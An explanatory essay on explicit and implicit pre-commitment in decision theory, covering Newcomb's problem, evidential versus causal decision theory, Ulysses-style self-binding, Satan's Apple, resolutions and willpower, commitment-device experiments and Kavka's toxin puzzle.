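# Explicit and implicit pre-commitment, and whether a choice shows that one was already committed

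## Committing in advance, and Newcomb's problem

Pre-commitment means settling in advance what one will do. It matters when other people react to what a person is going to do, and when the person expects to choose badly later. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning and decisions, describes the idea in game theory, where a credible commitment can force other players to act differently, and in psychology, where deciding today to work on an assignment tomorrow gives a person one more reason to do it. The idea also appears in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Several of the best-known puzzles in that field include a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the outcomes accordingly before the agent chooses.

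Neither Anna nor Ben will smoke this year. Anna has given a friend 500 dollars, which the friend keeps if she smokes. Ben has made no such arrangement, but he has never liked cigarettes, and everyone who knows him would bet that he will not smoke one.

Anna has made an explicit pre-commitment: a step, taken before the choice, that removes an option, makes it costlier or otherwise ties the agent to an act. Game theorists usually look only at the incentives, and on their view the deposit commits her if losing it would outweigh anything she could gain by smoking. Should a cigarette one evening be worth 600 dollars to her, she will smoke and pay. Ben's pre-commitment, if he has one, is implicit. He is such that he will not smoke, and no separate committing step comes into it. What he has is a disposition, a lasting state of an agent that makes a certain choice likely in a certain kind of situation.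 (Chris Leong, a contributor to the forum, draws a similar line between "formal" and "effective" pre-commitment.)

Calling Ben committed becomes useful when somebody predicts what a person like him will do and decides whether to pay him based on that prediction. Otherwise the word may seem too strong, since Ben promised nothing, and if he took up smoking tomorrow he would break no agreement and lose no deposit.

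### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008).

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

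| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's reliability. In his restatement of the problem for Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he asks the reader only to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor, based on its many correct past predictions. He suggests imagining a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting what they will do. He also stipulates that if the predictor expects the agent to leave the choice to some random event, it does not put the million in the box.

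The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

The expected-value argument favours taking only the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. Someone who takes only the opaque box can then expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Someone who takes both can expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. Taking one box still has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy is barely above one half.

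Many readers who wrote to Gardner took the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, and pointed out that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick replied that this oversimplifies the matter. People who accept the dominance argument fully expect to get $1,000, but still think taking both boxes is the best choice.

### Cause and evidence

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. One natural fix is to allow dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the possible states of the world are the same whatever the agent does. This would rule out the dominance argument for taking both boxes, because the opaque box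 is far more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

Nozick considered this repair and rejected it, using the example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One candidate carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son would somewhat prefer graduate school to a career in professional baseball. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because scholars in his position are more likely to carry the gene. Choosing baseball would change the son's estimate of who his father is without changing who his father is.

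The example is more persuasive about the gene than about the boxes. The son can presumably feel drawn to scholarship before he decides, and if so, he already has most of the bad news and his choice adds little. But Newcomb's predictor forecast the choice itself. Nozick wrote that anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why the hard case looks less clear than the easy one, and he demanded the same of readers who compared Newcomb's problem to a game in which the human openly moves first.

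Two general theories of choice grew out of this dispute. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes them as two versions of one formula. Let *w* range over all the ways the world might be, let *u*(*w*) be the value the agent sets on each, and let *cr* stand for the agent's credence, meaning degree of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(*w* : *a*) × *u*(*w*), summed over every *w*,

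where *cr*(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder. The theories differ in what they put there, and both tell the agent to pick an act with the highest total.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that we should judge an act by how good we expect the outcome to be, given that the act is performed. Its advocates fill the placeholder with the ordinary conditional credence *cr*(*w* | *a*), which is the credence that *w* and *a* both hold, divided by the credence in *a*. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing, as calculated above.

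According to causal decision theory (CDT), acts should be judged by their expected effects. Here the placeholder stands for the agent's credence in *w* "imaged" on *a*. Imaging on an act moves the credence in each possibility where the agent does something else to the most similar possibility where the agent performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, the most similar possibility has the same past, and therefore the same money in the box. If *q* is the agent's credence that the million is already there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *q* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever *q* is, so under CDT, as in the dominance argument, the agent should two-box even if the predictor never errs.

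### Rich one-boxers

Both camps agree that one-boxers tend to leave richer, and one-boxers use this as an argument, asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that a predictor who pays in advance for irrational behaviour will make irrational people wealthy. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying. It shows that causal decision theorists can hold their position consistently, but an evidential decision theorist will deny that an act can be irrational when a predictor reliably rewards it beforehand.

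Gibbard and Harper had a stronger argument, based on a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent can see whether the million is there, taking one box is no longer evidence about it, so EDT, like CDT, favours taking both. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find 1,000 dollars and an empty box. A person who would take only one box no matter what she saw would usually find the million in it.

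In that version, the agent profits from a policy, a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might face. Meacham's formal counterpart is a "comprehensive strategy", a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. An agent can follow a policy without having drawn it up, just as Ben avoids cigarettes without having resolved to. A policy can also be worth having even if one of its acts, considered at the time of acting, costs the agent money.

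According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may grant that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the choice comes. On this view, someone who takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars made the rational choice but had prepared badly for it. The position is coherent, but it has the odd implication that the best-prepared agent will go on to act irrationally.

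### Prediction without determinism

In Gardner's column, Nozick says that neither determinism nor predictability implies the other, though a predictor this good can make the agent's choice seem determined. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. A being might correctly predict an uncaused decision, perhaps by seeing ahead in time. And the laws might fix every event without being recursive, in which case nobody could predict events by step-by-step calculation.

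Being disposed to make a choice is different from being determined to make it. Ben's dislike of cigarettes makes it likely that he will abstain, and it would do so even if determinism were false. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature also fix the choice of someone who changes her mind four times on the way to the boxes and has no settled tendency. Whether she counts as already committed to her final choice depends on how broadly one defines "implicit".

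### How philosophers divide

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after half a century of argument. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 31.19% favored one-boxing, 39.03% favored two-boxing, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) These shares are based on 1,071 people. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know it well enough to answer, more than for any other main question in the survey.

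Specialists lean much more towards two boxes. In a breakdown of the same survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of decision theorists take both and 21% take one, although the group has only 48 people, so that is about 35 against 10. Gardner's readers in the 1970s leaned towards one box. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some form of cheating and four argued that the predictor could not exist. Training in decision theory may persuade people to take both boxes, or people already inclined to take both may be more likely to study the subject, and the figures fit either explanation.

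### What to ask of a commitment

The vote leaves open whether a one-boxer has committed herself to anything and, if so, when. We can settle this, for her or for anyone else who seems bound to a future act, only by asking what the commitment consists of, who can detect it, and whether the later choice reveals it.

The first two answers are easy for Anna. Her commitment consists of 500 dollars that someone else holds, and anyone who learns of the arrangement can see it without knowing anything about her character. Ben's commitment consists of a lasting fact about him, which his friends know from years of acquaintance but a stranger does not. Newcomb's predictor also knows this kind of fact about the agent, but has better means of finding it out than friends do. According to LessWrong, a pre-commitment secures the million as long as the predictor can detect it, and binds the agent as long as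 she follows through.

It is harder to say whether the choice reveals the commitment, even for the smokers. Neither Anna nor Ben smoked during the year, and someone who knew only that could not tell which of them had money at stake.

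## Ulysses and other explicit devices for binding oneself

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he asks for release. When he hears the song, he signals to them to untie him, but they tighten the ropes and row on.

The economist Robert Strotz opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), a paper about people whose plans stop appealing to them when the time comes to carry them out, with a passage from this story. Strotz thought that a person who foresees this can either precommit or plan consistently. To precommit, she closes off later choices so that her behaviour will match what she wants now. To plan consistently, she rules out the plans she would later abandon and chooses the best of the rest. Without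 ropes, a consistent planner in Ulysses' position would take another route and miss the song.

Ropes and a crew with plugged ears hold Ulysses to his plan, and anyone on deck can see them. But nobody could tell from the ship's course what he wanted as it passed the island, because by then he wanted to change course.

### Fewer options, or dearer ones

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) turned the story into a general account of self-binding. According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster holds that an agent commits herself if her act leaves her later with only some of the options she would otherwise have had, and no new ones. Elster adds that the act of binding must be easier and require less sacrifice than doing the right thing later without it.

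Verbeek thinks this is too narrow. The cost of the binding act doesn't affect whether it removes an option. And a man who goes to an evening lecture so that his friends can't call him into a bar has surely committed himself, even though the lecture also gives him options he wouldn't have had on the way home.

Anna's deposit of 500 dollars against smoking fails Elster's condition too, since she can still smoke. Elster treats deposits as a separate technique, in which the agent arranges things so that she will keep preferring the right act. Economists often use a wider definition. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, who define a commitment device as one that makes some future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Their definition also requires that the agent would pay something for this even if it brought no other benefit, and that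 she isn't doing it to influence anyone else.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling was interested in binding oneself to influence others. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 if he had to. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Unlike Ulysses' ropes, which would have held him even if the Sirens had never noticed them, the bet works only if the seller knows about it and believes that the buyer can't cancel it.

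### Extra options or extra willpower

Ulysses and the house buyer both rely on something outside themselves. People also talk of binding themselves by resolve alone, and Meacham separates the two ideas. On the options reading, an agent who can bind herself has extra acts to choose from. On the willpower reading, she has the same acts as anyone else but always carries out what she plans.

He makes the options reading exact with a decision tree. Each point in the tree, or node, is a decision problem, made up of the agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. An arrow for each act leads to the next node or to a final outcome. To build what Meacham calls the "binding closure" of the tree:

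1. Take any node.
2. List every comprehensive strategy, Meacham's formal version of a policy.
3. For each strategy, add one new act at that node. Its outcome is the one the agent would have reached by following the strategy from there on.
4. Do the same at every other node.

The new acts lead straight to an outcome at the end of the tree. Ulysses first chooses whether to avoid the island or sail past it. If he sails past, he then chooses whether to hold his course or turn towards the singing. He knows he would turn, so if he cannot bind himself, he should avoid the island. The binding closure adds an act at the first node that has the same outcome as sailing past and holding course, so he hears the song and lives. The ropes give him something close to this act. Meacham also allows acts that bind the agent at only some nodes, which is closer to what Ulysses does, since the ropes come off once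 the ship is clear.

An agent who follows standard decision theory, Meacham's name for both EDT and CDT, is helped only by extra options, such as being tied up. Willpower doesn't help her. If she plans only acts that the theory will recommend when the time comes, she would have done them anyway. If she plans an act that the theory will then forbid, she can't carry it out and still follow the theory. She can choose to be tied up, however, because that option has the highest expected utility when she chooses it.

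This argument settles less about willpower than it may seem to, because it depends on defining the agent as someone who maximises expected utility at every node. Meacham himself mentions that one could describe an iron-willed agent's making up her mind as choosing an act that leads straight to the planned outcome. Her resolve would then be another option in the tree.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, use the following case to show how much the ability to bind oneself can be worth. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he will have offered her every piece within two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its share of the apple. She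 loses her place in the Garden of Eden, and with it 10 units of utility, if and only if she accepts infinitely many pieces.

| Pieces Eve takes | Utility from apple | Loss of Eden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The first three | 7/8 | 0 | 7/8 |
| The first ten | 1,023/1,024 | 0 | 1,023/1,024 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

When Satan offers the first piece, Eve can reason that if she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to accept only finitely many, she will keep Eden even if she takes this one too. Either way, taking it leaves her 1/2 better off. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all, even if she foresees that she will finish with 1 − 10 = −9, nine units worse than if she had refused everything.

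The argument assumes that Eve regards her choices as independent. If she thought that taking the first piece was a strong sign that she would take the rest, evidential decision theory could imply that she should refuse it.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first 100 pieces and no more, which gives her almost the whole apple and lets her stay in Eden. There is no best number to commit to, because one more piece is always slightly better. Meacham deals with this by letting the theory permit any act whose expected utility is close enough to the upper limit.

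Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, treat the apple as one example of a wider pattern. The value of taking the first *n* pieces rises towards 1 as *n* grows, but the value of taking them all is far below 1. They point out that an agent like Eve is vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her poorer, even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

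An agent can get into similar trouble in a finite case. In an example Meacham takes from Reed Richter, a man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. He knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in and will probably be waiting there. He can reach either city in an hour, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so according to causal decision theory he should turn round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He spends four hours going back and forth in the desert, thirsty and tired, until nightfall is so close that he has to go to the nearer city. If he could bind himself at the start, he would pick a city and walk there.

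### Is the theory at fault?

Arntzenius and colleagues think that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in some situations, so they don't blame decision theory for what happens to Eve. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

The principle would change the argument over why one-boxers get rich. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, followers of EDT usually leave with $1,000. If they could bind themselves before looking, they would commit to taking only one box, and the predictor would put the million in it. Under the principle, the fact that they leave with less would therefore not count against EDT.

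Arntzenius has another case in which EDT does badly. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction because it has no effect on the game, so she always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7 overall. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is told she will win and loses less if she is told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 overall. Given the chance, she would bind herself to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so under the Binding Principle this result doesn't count against EDT either. The principle can't be used to defend CDT in the same way, because binding can't help a follower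 of CDT when the predictor made its forecast before she was born.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding acts to a decision problem makes it a different problem. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself doesn't defend a theory's advice in the situation she was actually in. He compares this defence to one about the traveller to Damascus, who would have a 50% chance of living if he could toss a coin that Death can't predict. Such a coin would help him, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the ground that an omniscient agent wouldn't have needed it.

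Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a decision rule is not to blame for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules do avoid it. Under one of them, which he calls "cohesive decision theory", the agent should do whatever she would earlier have bound herself to do. If Eve followed that rule, she could stop after 100 pieces without any device.

Meacham seems right that Eve's ruin is some evidence against standard decision theory, though it is hard to say how much. An Eve who stops at 100 pieces has to refuse the next one even though she knows it would give her a little more apple and would not get her expelled from Eden. Meacham admits that the alternative rules also have counterintuitive consequences.

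### Can a decision bind without a device?

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends an agent who can keep to a plan without binding herself. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will do later and works around it, which Strotz called consistent planning. A "resolute" chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it, even at points where she would have chosen differently if she had made no plan. McClennen's argument for resolute choice is largely practical, since ropes and penalties use up resources that a person who can do without them keeps.

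Elster thought nobody could choose against her preference at the time of choice, because he defined preferring one option to another as choosing it when offered both. Verbeek, following the economist Amartya Sen, rejects that definition. He treats preferences as judgements about which option is better, and a person can have reason to distrust her own judgement.

Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker on his way home, where Penelope has dinner waiting. His route passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He would rather go home, but he expects to prefer the bar once they call to him. If he takes another street, he makes what Verbeek calls a causal commitment, which changes what he can do. If he decides to go home and keeps to the decision, he makes a rational commitment. He can still walk into the bar, but his decision makes it irrational to do so.

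Scott Shapiro proposed that a genuine decision removes the other option, much as a rope would. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will. We also couldn't criticise Ulysses for breaking his decision, because if he went into the bar, he had never really decided against it.

Verbeek argues that a decision Ulysses made earlier in the day should carry more weight than what he wants at the door of the bar, because there he will have to choose quickly and is more likely to make a mistake. Once he has decided, he has no reason to reconsider without new information, and he had already foreseen the pull of the bar. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" but expects his preferences to change, as he has seen happen with older boys. Mark has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at 16, so he shouldn't commit himself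 to avoiding girls. Someone who doubts that he will be able to act on his decision should use a causal device.

The main objection is that a person could then create a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Verbeek replies that decisions sometimes do create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. It lands tails, and fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane, although it would have been just as fair to assign heads to Jane and tails to Peter.

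The example is convincing, but the mother's decision gave one child a claim against her, and nobody has such a claim on Ulysses' evening. Verbeek concedes that Ulysses' reasons may all depend on his judgement being worse at the bar. His earlier decision would then bind him as a doctor's advice does, a comparison Verbeek takes from Govert den Hartogh, and would stop binding him once he had good reason to trust himself. But people who are tempted often feel sure of their judgement.

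Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, agrees that a decision can guide later conduct without physically restraining the agent, but he gives it less power over an agent who has changed her mind. He holds that she may act on an old decision without reconsidering it only if she has good reason to believe she would reach the same conclusion. Homer's Ulysses knows he would reach a different one, so such a decision would not replace being tied to the mast.

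### Resolutions and the refusal to reconsider

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton asks how people ever keep their decisions, since they often fail to even when keeping them would be rational. For him, a resolution is an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires that the agent expects to have later, and willpower is the ability to keep it by refusing to reconsider. The agent can remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it, but she doesn't suspend it while she thinks about whether to go on. Holton compares reminding oneself in this way to inspecting the bolts on a sluice gate without taking them out.

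Holton draws on Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see either reward did not wait as long. Some of those who lasted longest covered their eyes, sang to themselves or made up games, and one took a nap. This fits Holton's view that thinking about the reward leads people to reconsider their decision, although he notes that a child who has fallen asleep is no longer exercising willpower.

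Holton also compares willpower to a muscle that tires. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. This part of his case has since weakened, because in 2016 23 laboratories led by Martin Hagger repeated a different test of the same effect and found an effect close to zero. Holton had already cautioned that such experiments, even if sound, do not show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

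In a later book, Holton describes a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Bruxvoort reports Alida Liberman's objection that if a person's desire to watch another episode of a television show is strong enough to threaten her intention to turn it off, it should also threaten her intention not to reconsider. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire to stay firm, supported by the wish to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort doubts that this wish will have much influence during temptation, which makes some reasons more vivid than others.

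The objection shows that adding a second intention guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that resolutions never hold. Bruxvoort advises becoming the kind of person who isn't tempted. Someone who managed this would be implicitly committed, like Ben, and would need no device or resolution.

### What buying a device shows

An economist who sees a person pay to restrict her own choices will usually infer that she expects to choose badly and wants to prevent it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested demand for such restrictions with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had risen by 81 percentage points more among all the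 clients offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, which fits the economist's usual inference.

People can also bind themselves badly. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on low-income savers, clients chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Average bank savings rose a great deal, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have set penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. Taking an explicit step to bind themselves neither made these clients save as planned nor showed that they would.

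Evidence from a gym weakens the usual inference further. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people contracts that penalised them for missing a target and gave no financial gain for meeting it. Many took contracts to go to the gym more often, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also took a contract to go less often, and it is hard to see what single temptation both contracts could guard against. Carrera and colleagues found little connection between signing and either actual or perceived time inconsistency, the tendency to depart from one's earlier plans. Giving people information that made them more aware of this tendency reduced demand for the contracts. Some people may sign because they misjudge what a contract is worth to them, or because signing seems the approved thing to do.

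Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, ask whether researchers have measured people's expectations too crudely. They note that people's predictions of their own behaviour do not seem to predict whether they want commitment devices. A single prediction can hide a lot of doubt. Someone may name the amount of work she is most likely to do next week while giving it only a 40% chance, and expect to do less otherwise. Coutts and Toussaert plan an experiment with 1,000 people in Britain and will ask most of them how likely they are to do each possible amount. All participants can then pay a penny to remove an option from next week's choice, or a penny to add one to an empty list. The plan includes a pilot with 58 people, too few to settle the question.

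People can have reasons to refuse a device that are unrelated to how firmly they are committed. In five experiments with 2,280 participants, Kristal (2022), in *Essays on Precommitment*, found that using precommitment rather than willpower to reach a goal harms a person's reputation. In two field experiments with 4,459 people, she found that stressing the importance of willpower can lead people away from more effective strategies such as precommitment. A client of the Philippine bank might also have declined the locked account because she saved steadily without it or might need the money in an emergency.

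If Anna's friend had offered to hold 500 dollars for Ben on the same terms, Ben would probably have said no, since he had no cigarettes to guard against. A smoker who didn't intend to quit would also have said no.

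## Newcomb's problem with advance warning, and the toxin puzzle

Suppose Anna learns on Monday that she will face the two boxes on Friday, and that the predictor will study her on Wednesday before making its forecast. The dominance argument doesn't apply on Monday, because what she does then can still affect what goes into the opaque box. If she commits to taking only that box, the predictor will probably find this out on Wednesday, forecast that she will do so, and put the million in.

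Under causal decision theory, she should therefore commit. Evidential decision theory also permits this, although its followers would take one box on Friday anyway. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

Anna could commit herself cheaply by giving a friend $2,000 on Monday, which the friend would return unless she took both boxes. Taking the second box would then gain her $1,000 but cost her the $2,000. Any deposit above $1,000 is enough, provided the predictor can detect it.

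Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT favours taking both. They had been persuaded by the fact that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. That is a good reason for Anna to commit on Monday, but it doesn't yet settle what she should do on Friday if she hasn't committed.

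### What binding is worth

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who has bound herself to one box finds the million with probability *p*, so she can expect

1,000,000 × *p* dollars.

An agent who will take both boxes always gets the $1,000, and gets the million as well if the predictor is wrong. She can expect

1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars.

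Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the value of binding to someone who would otherwise take both boxes:

(2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars.

| Accuracy *p* | Bound to one box | Takes both boxes | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
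| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Binding oneself to take only one box increases expected winnings if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, a two-boxer who cares only about expected money should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to have someone bind her to that choice.

The same calculations supported one-boxing in the original problem, but causal decision theorists rejected them there because the choice came too late to affect the money. Here these theorists can accept the calculations, because binding oneself on Monday changes what the predictor will find on Wednesday.

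Someone who would take one box anyway gains nothing by binding herself, assuming the predictor can predict her choice just as well without it. This applies to followers of EDT, except in the version where both boxes are transparent.

### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information it uses for its forecast. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and she should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second, Burgess holds, the evidence unequivocally supports taking both boxes.

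The second stage begins when the predictor gathers its information, which may be before the money goes into the box. If Anna first hears of the game on Thursday, after the predictor has gathered its information, she is already in the second stage, even if the predictor won't fill the box until Friday morning.

Burgess treats Newcomb's problem as one in which a common cause produces both the prediction and the choice. He thinks the usual calculation in favour of one-boxing relies on evidence the agent doesn't have while she is deliberating. The expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing are each based on the evidence she would gain by making that choice. If we hold her actual evidence fixed, two-boxing has the better expected outcome.

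A follower of EDT can reply that Anna already has the relevant evidence, because she knows how reliable the predictor is and can infer how likely the million is given each choice. Burgess's distinction is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks acts should be judged by those conditional probabilities. But his advice for the first stage doesn't depend on the distinction, and a one-boxer can accept that advice too.

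The two pieces of advice are easy to combine if Anna commits herself with a deposit or a rope. They are harder to combine if she only makes a decision, because on Monday she would have to decide to do something on Friday that she already believes will be irrational by then.

### Does a bound agent decide?

Schwarz uses "committing" to mean what Arntzenius and colleagues call binding. He describes Anna as turning her later self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. On Friday she carries out the plan without considering her information or goals, so she doesn't decide to one-box or to do anything else. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, but can't rationally decide to.

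This fits an agent tied up so that she can reach only one box, but not Anna if she has left a deposit. She can still take both boxes on Friday, but decides not to because the second box would cost her more than it contains. Her decision is rational according to causal decision theory. Schwarz can say that a deposit isn't binding in his sense and changes the payoffs of the original problem. But it is an explicit pre-commitment, and it secures the million without making her an automaton.

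Resolutions are a harder test. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and so has a policy of drinking only one glass. Halfway through dinner, she would rather have a second glass, just this once. She might keep to her policy by not reopening the question, as Holton recommends, or she might reopen it, admit that she now prefers the second glass, and still refuse.

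Bratman thinks the drinker can rationally refuse the second glass even after she has reconsidered. Plans must be fairly stable to help people organise their lives, so there is a presumption in favour of following through. A clear preference for something else normally defeats this presumption, and ignoring such a preference would be what he calls "policy worship". But the drinker also knows that she will later regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses it. This can prevent her present preference from defeating the presumption.

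The person Bratman describes compares her options and acts on the result, so she decides. Even if she never reopens the question, she is unlike an automaton, because she could reopen it and presumably would if her work for the evening fell through. Schwarz's claim is true of binding as he defines it, but not of everyone who keeps an earlier commitment.

His further claim, that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, is less affected. Suppose Anna has only resolved to take one box, and on Friday she does so and finds the million. She has little to regret, but she knows that taking the other box as well would have made her $1,000 richer. Unlike the drinker, who will be glad that she refused the second glass, Anna has no similar reason to be glad that she left $1,000 behind. To defend her decision on Friday, we would need to show that Monday's resolution can make it rational to take one box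 even though she would do better by breaking the resolution.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a case that raises the same difficulty but involves no prediction of what anyone will do. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you intend at midnight to drink the toxin the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. A brain scanner will determine whether you have the intention at midnight, and you have no doubt that it works.

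Most people would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But if you plan at midnight to take the money and skip the illness, which the offer at first seems to allow, you don't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, you intend to intend to drink.

Kavka's contract excludes arrangements that would give you a reason to drink, such as promising someone that you will, signing an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you refuse. It also excludes hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and making yourself forget the relevant facts.

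His argument that you can't form the intention runs as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that.
2. You will therefore have no reason to drink, and a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. Intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so you can't intend an act that you have no reason to perform, at least when you have substantial reasons against it.
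5. So you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin.

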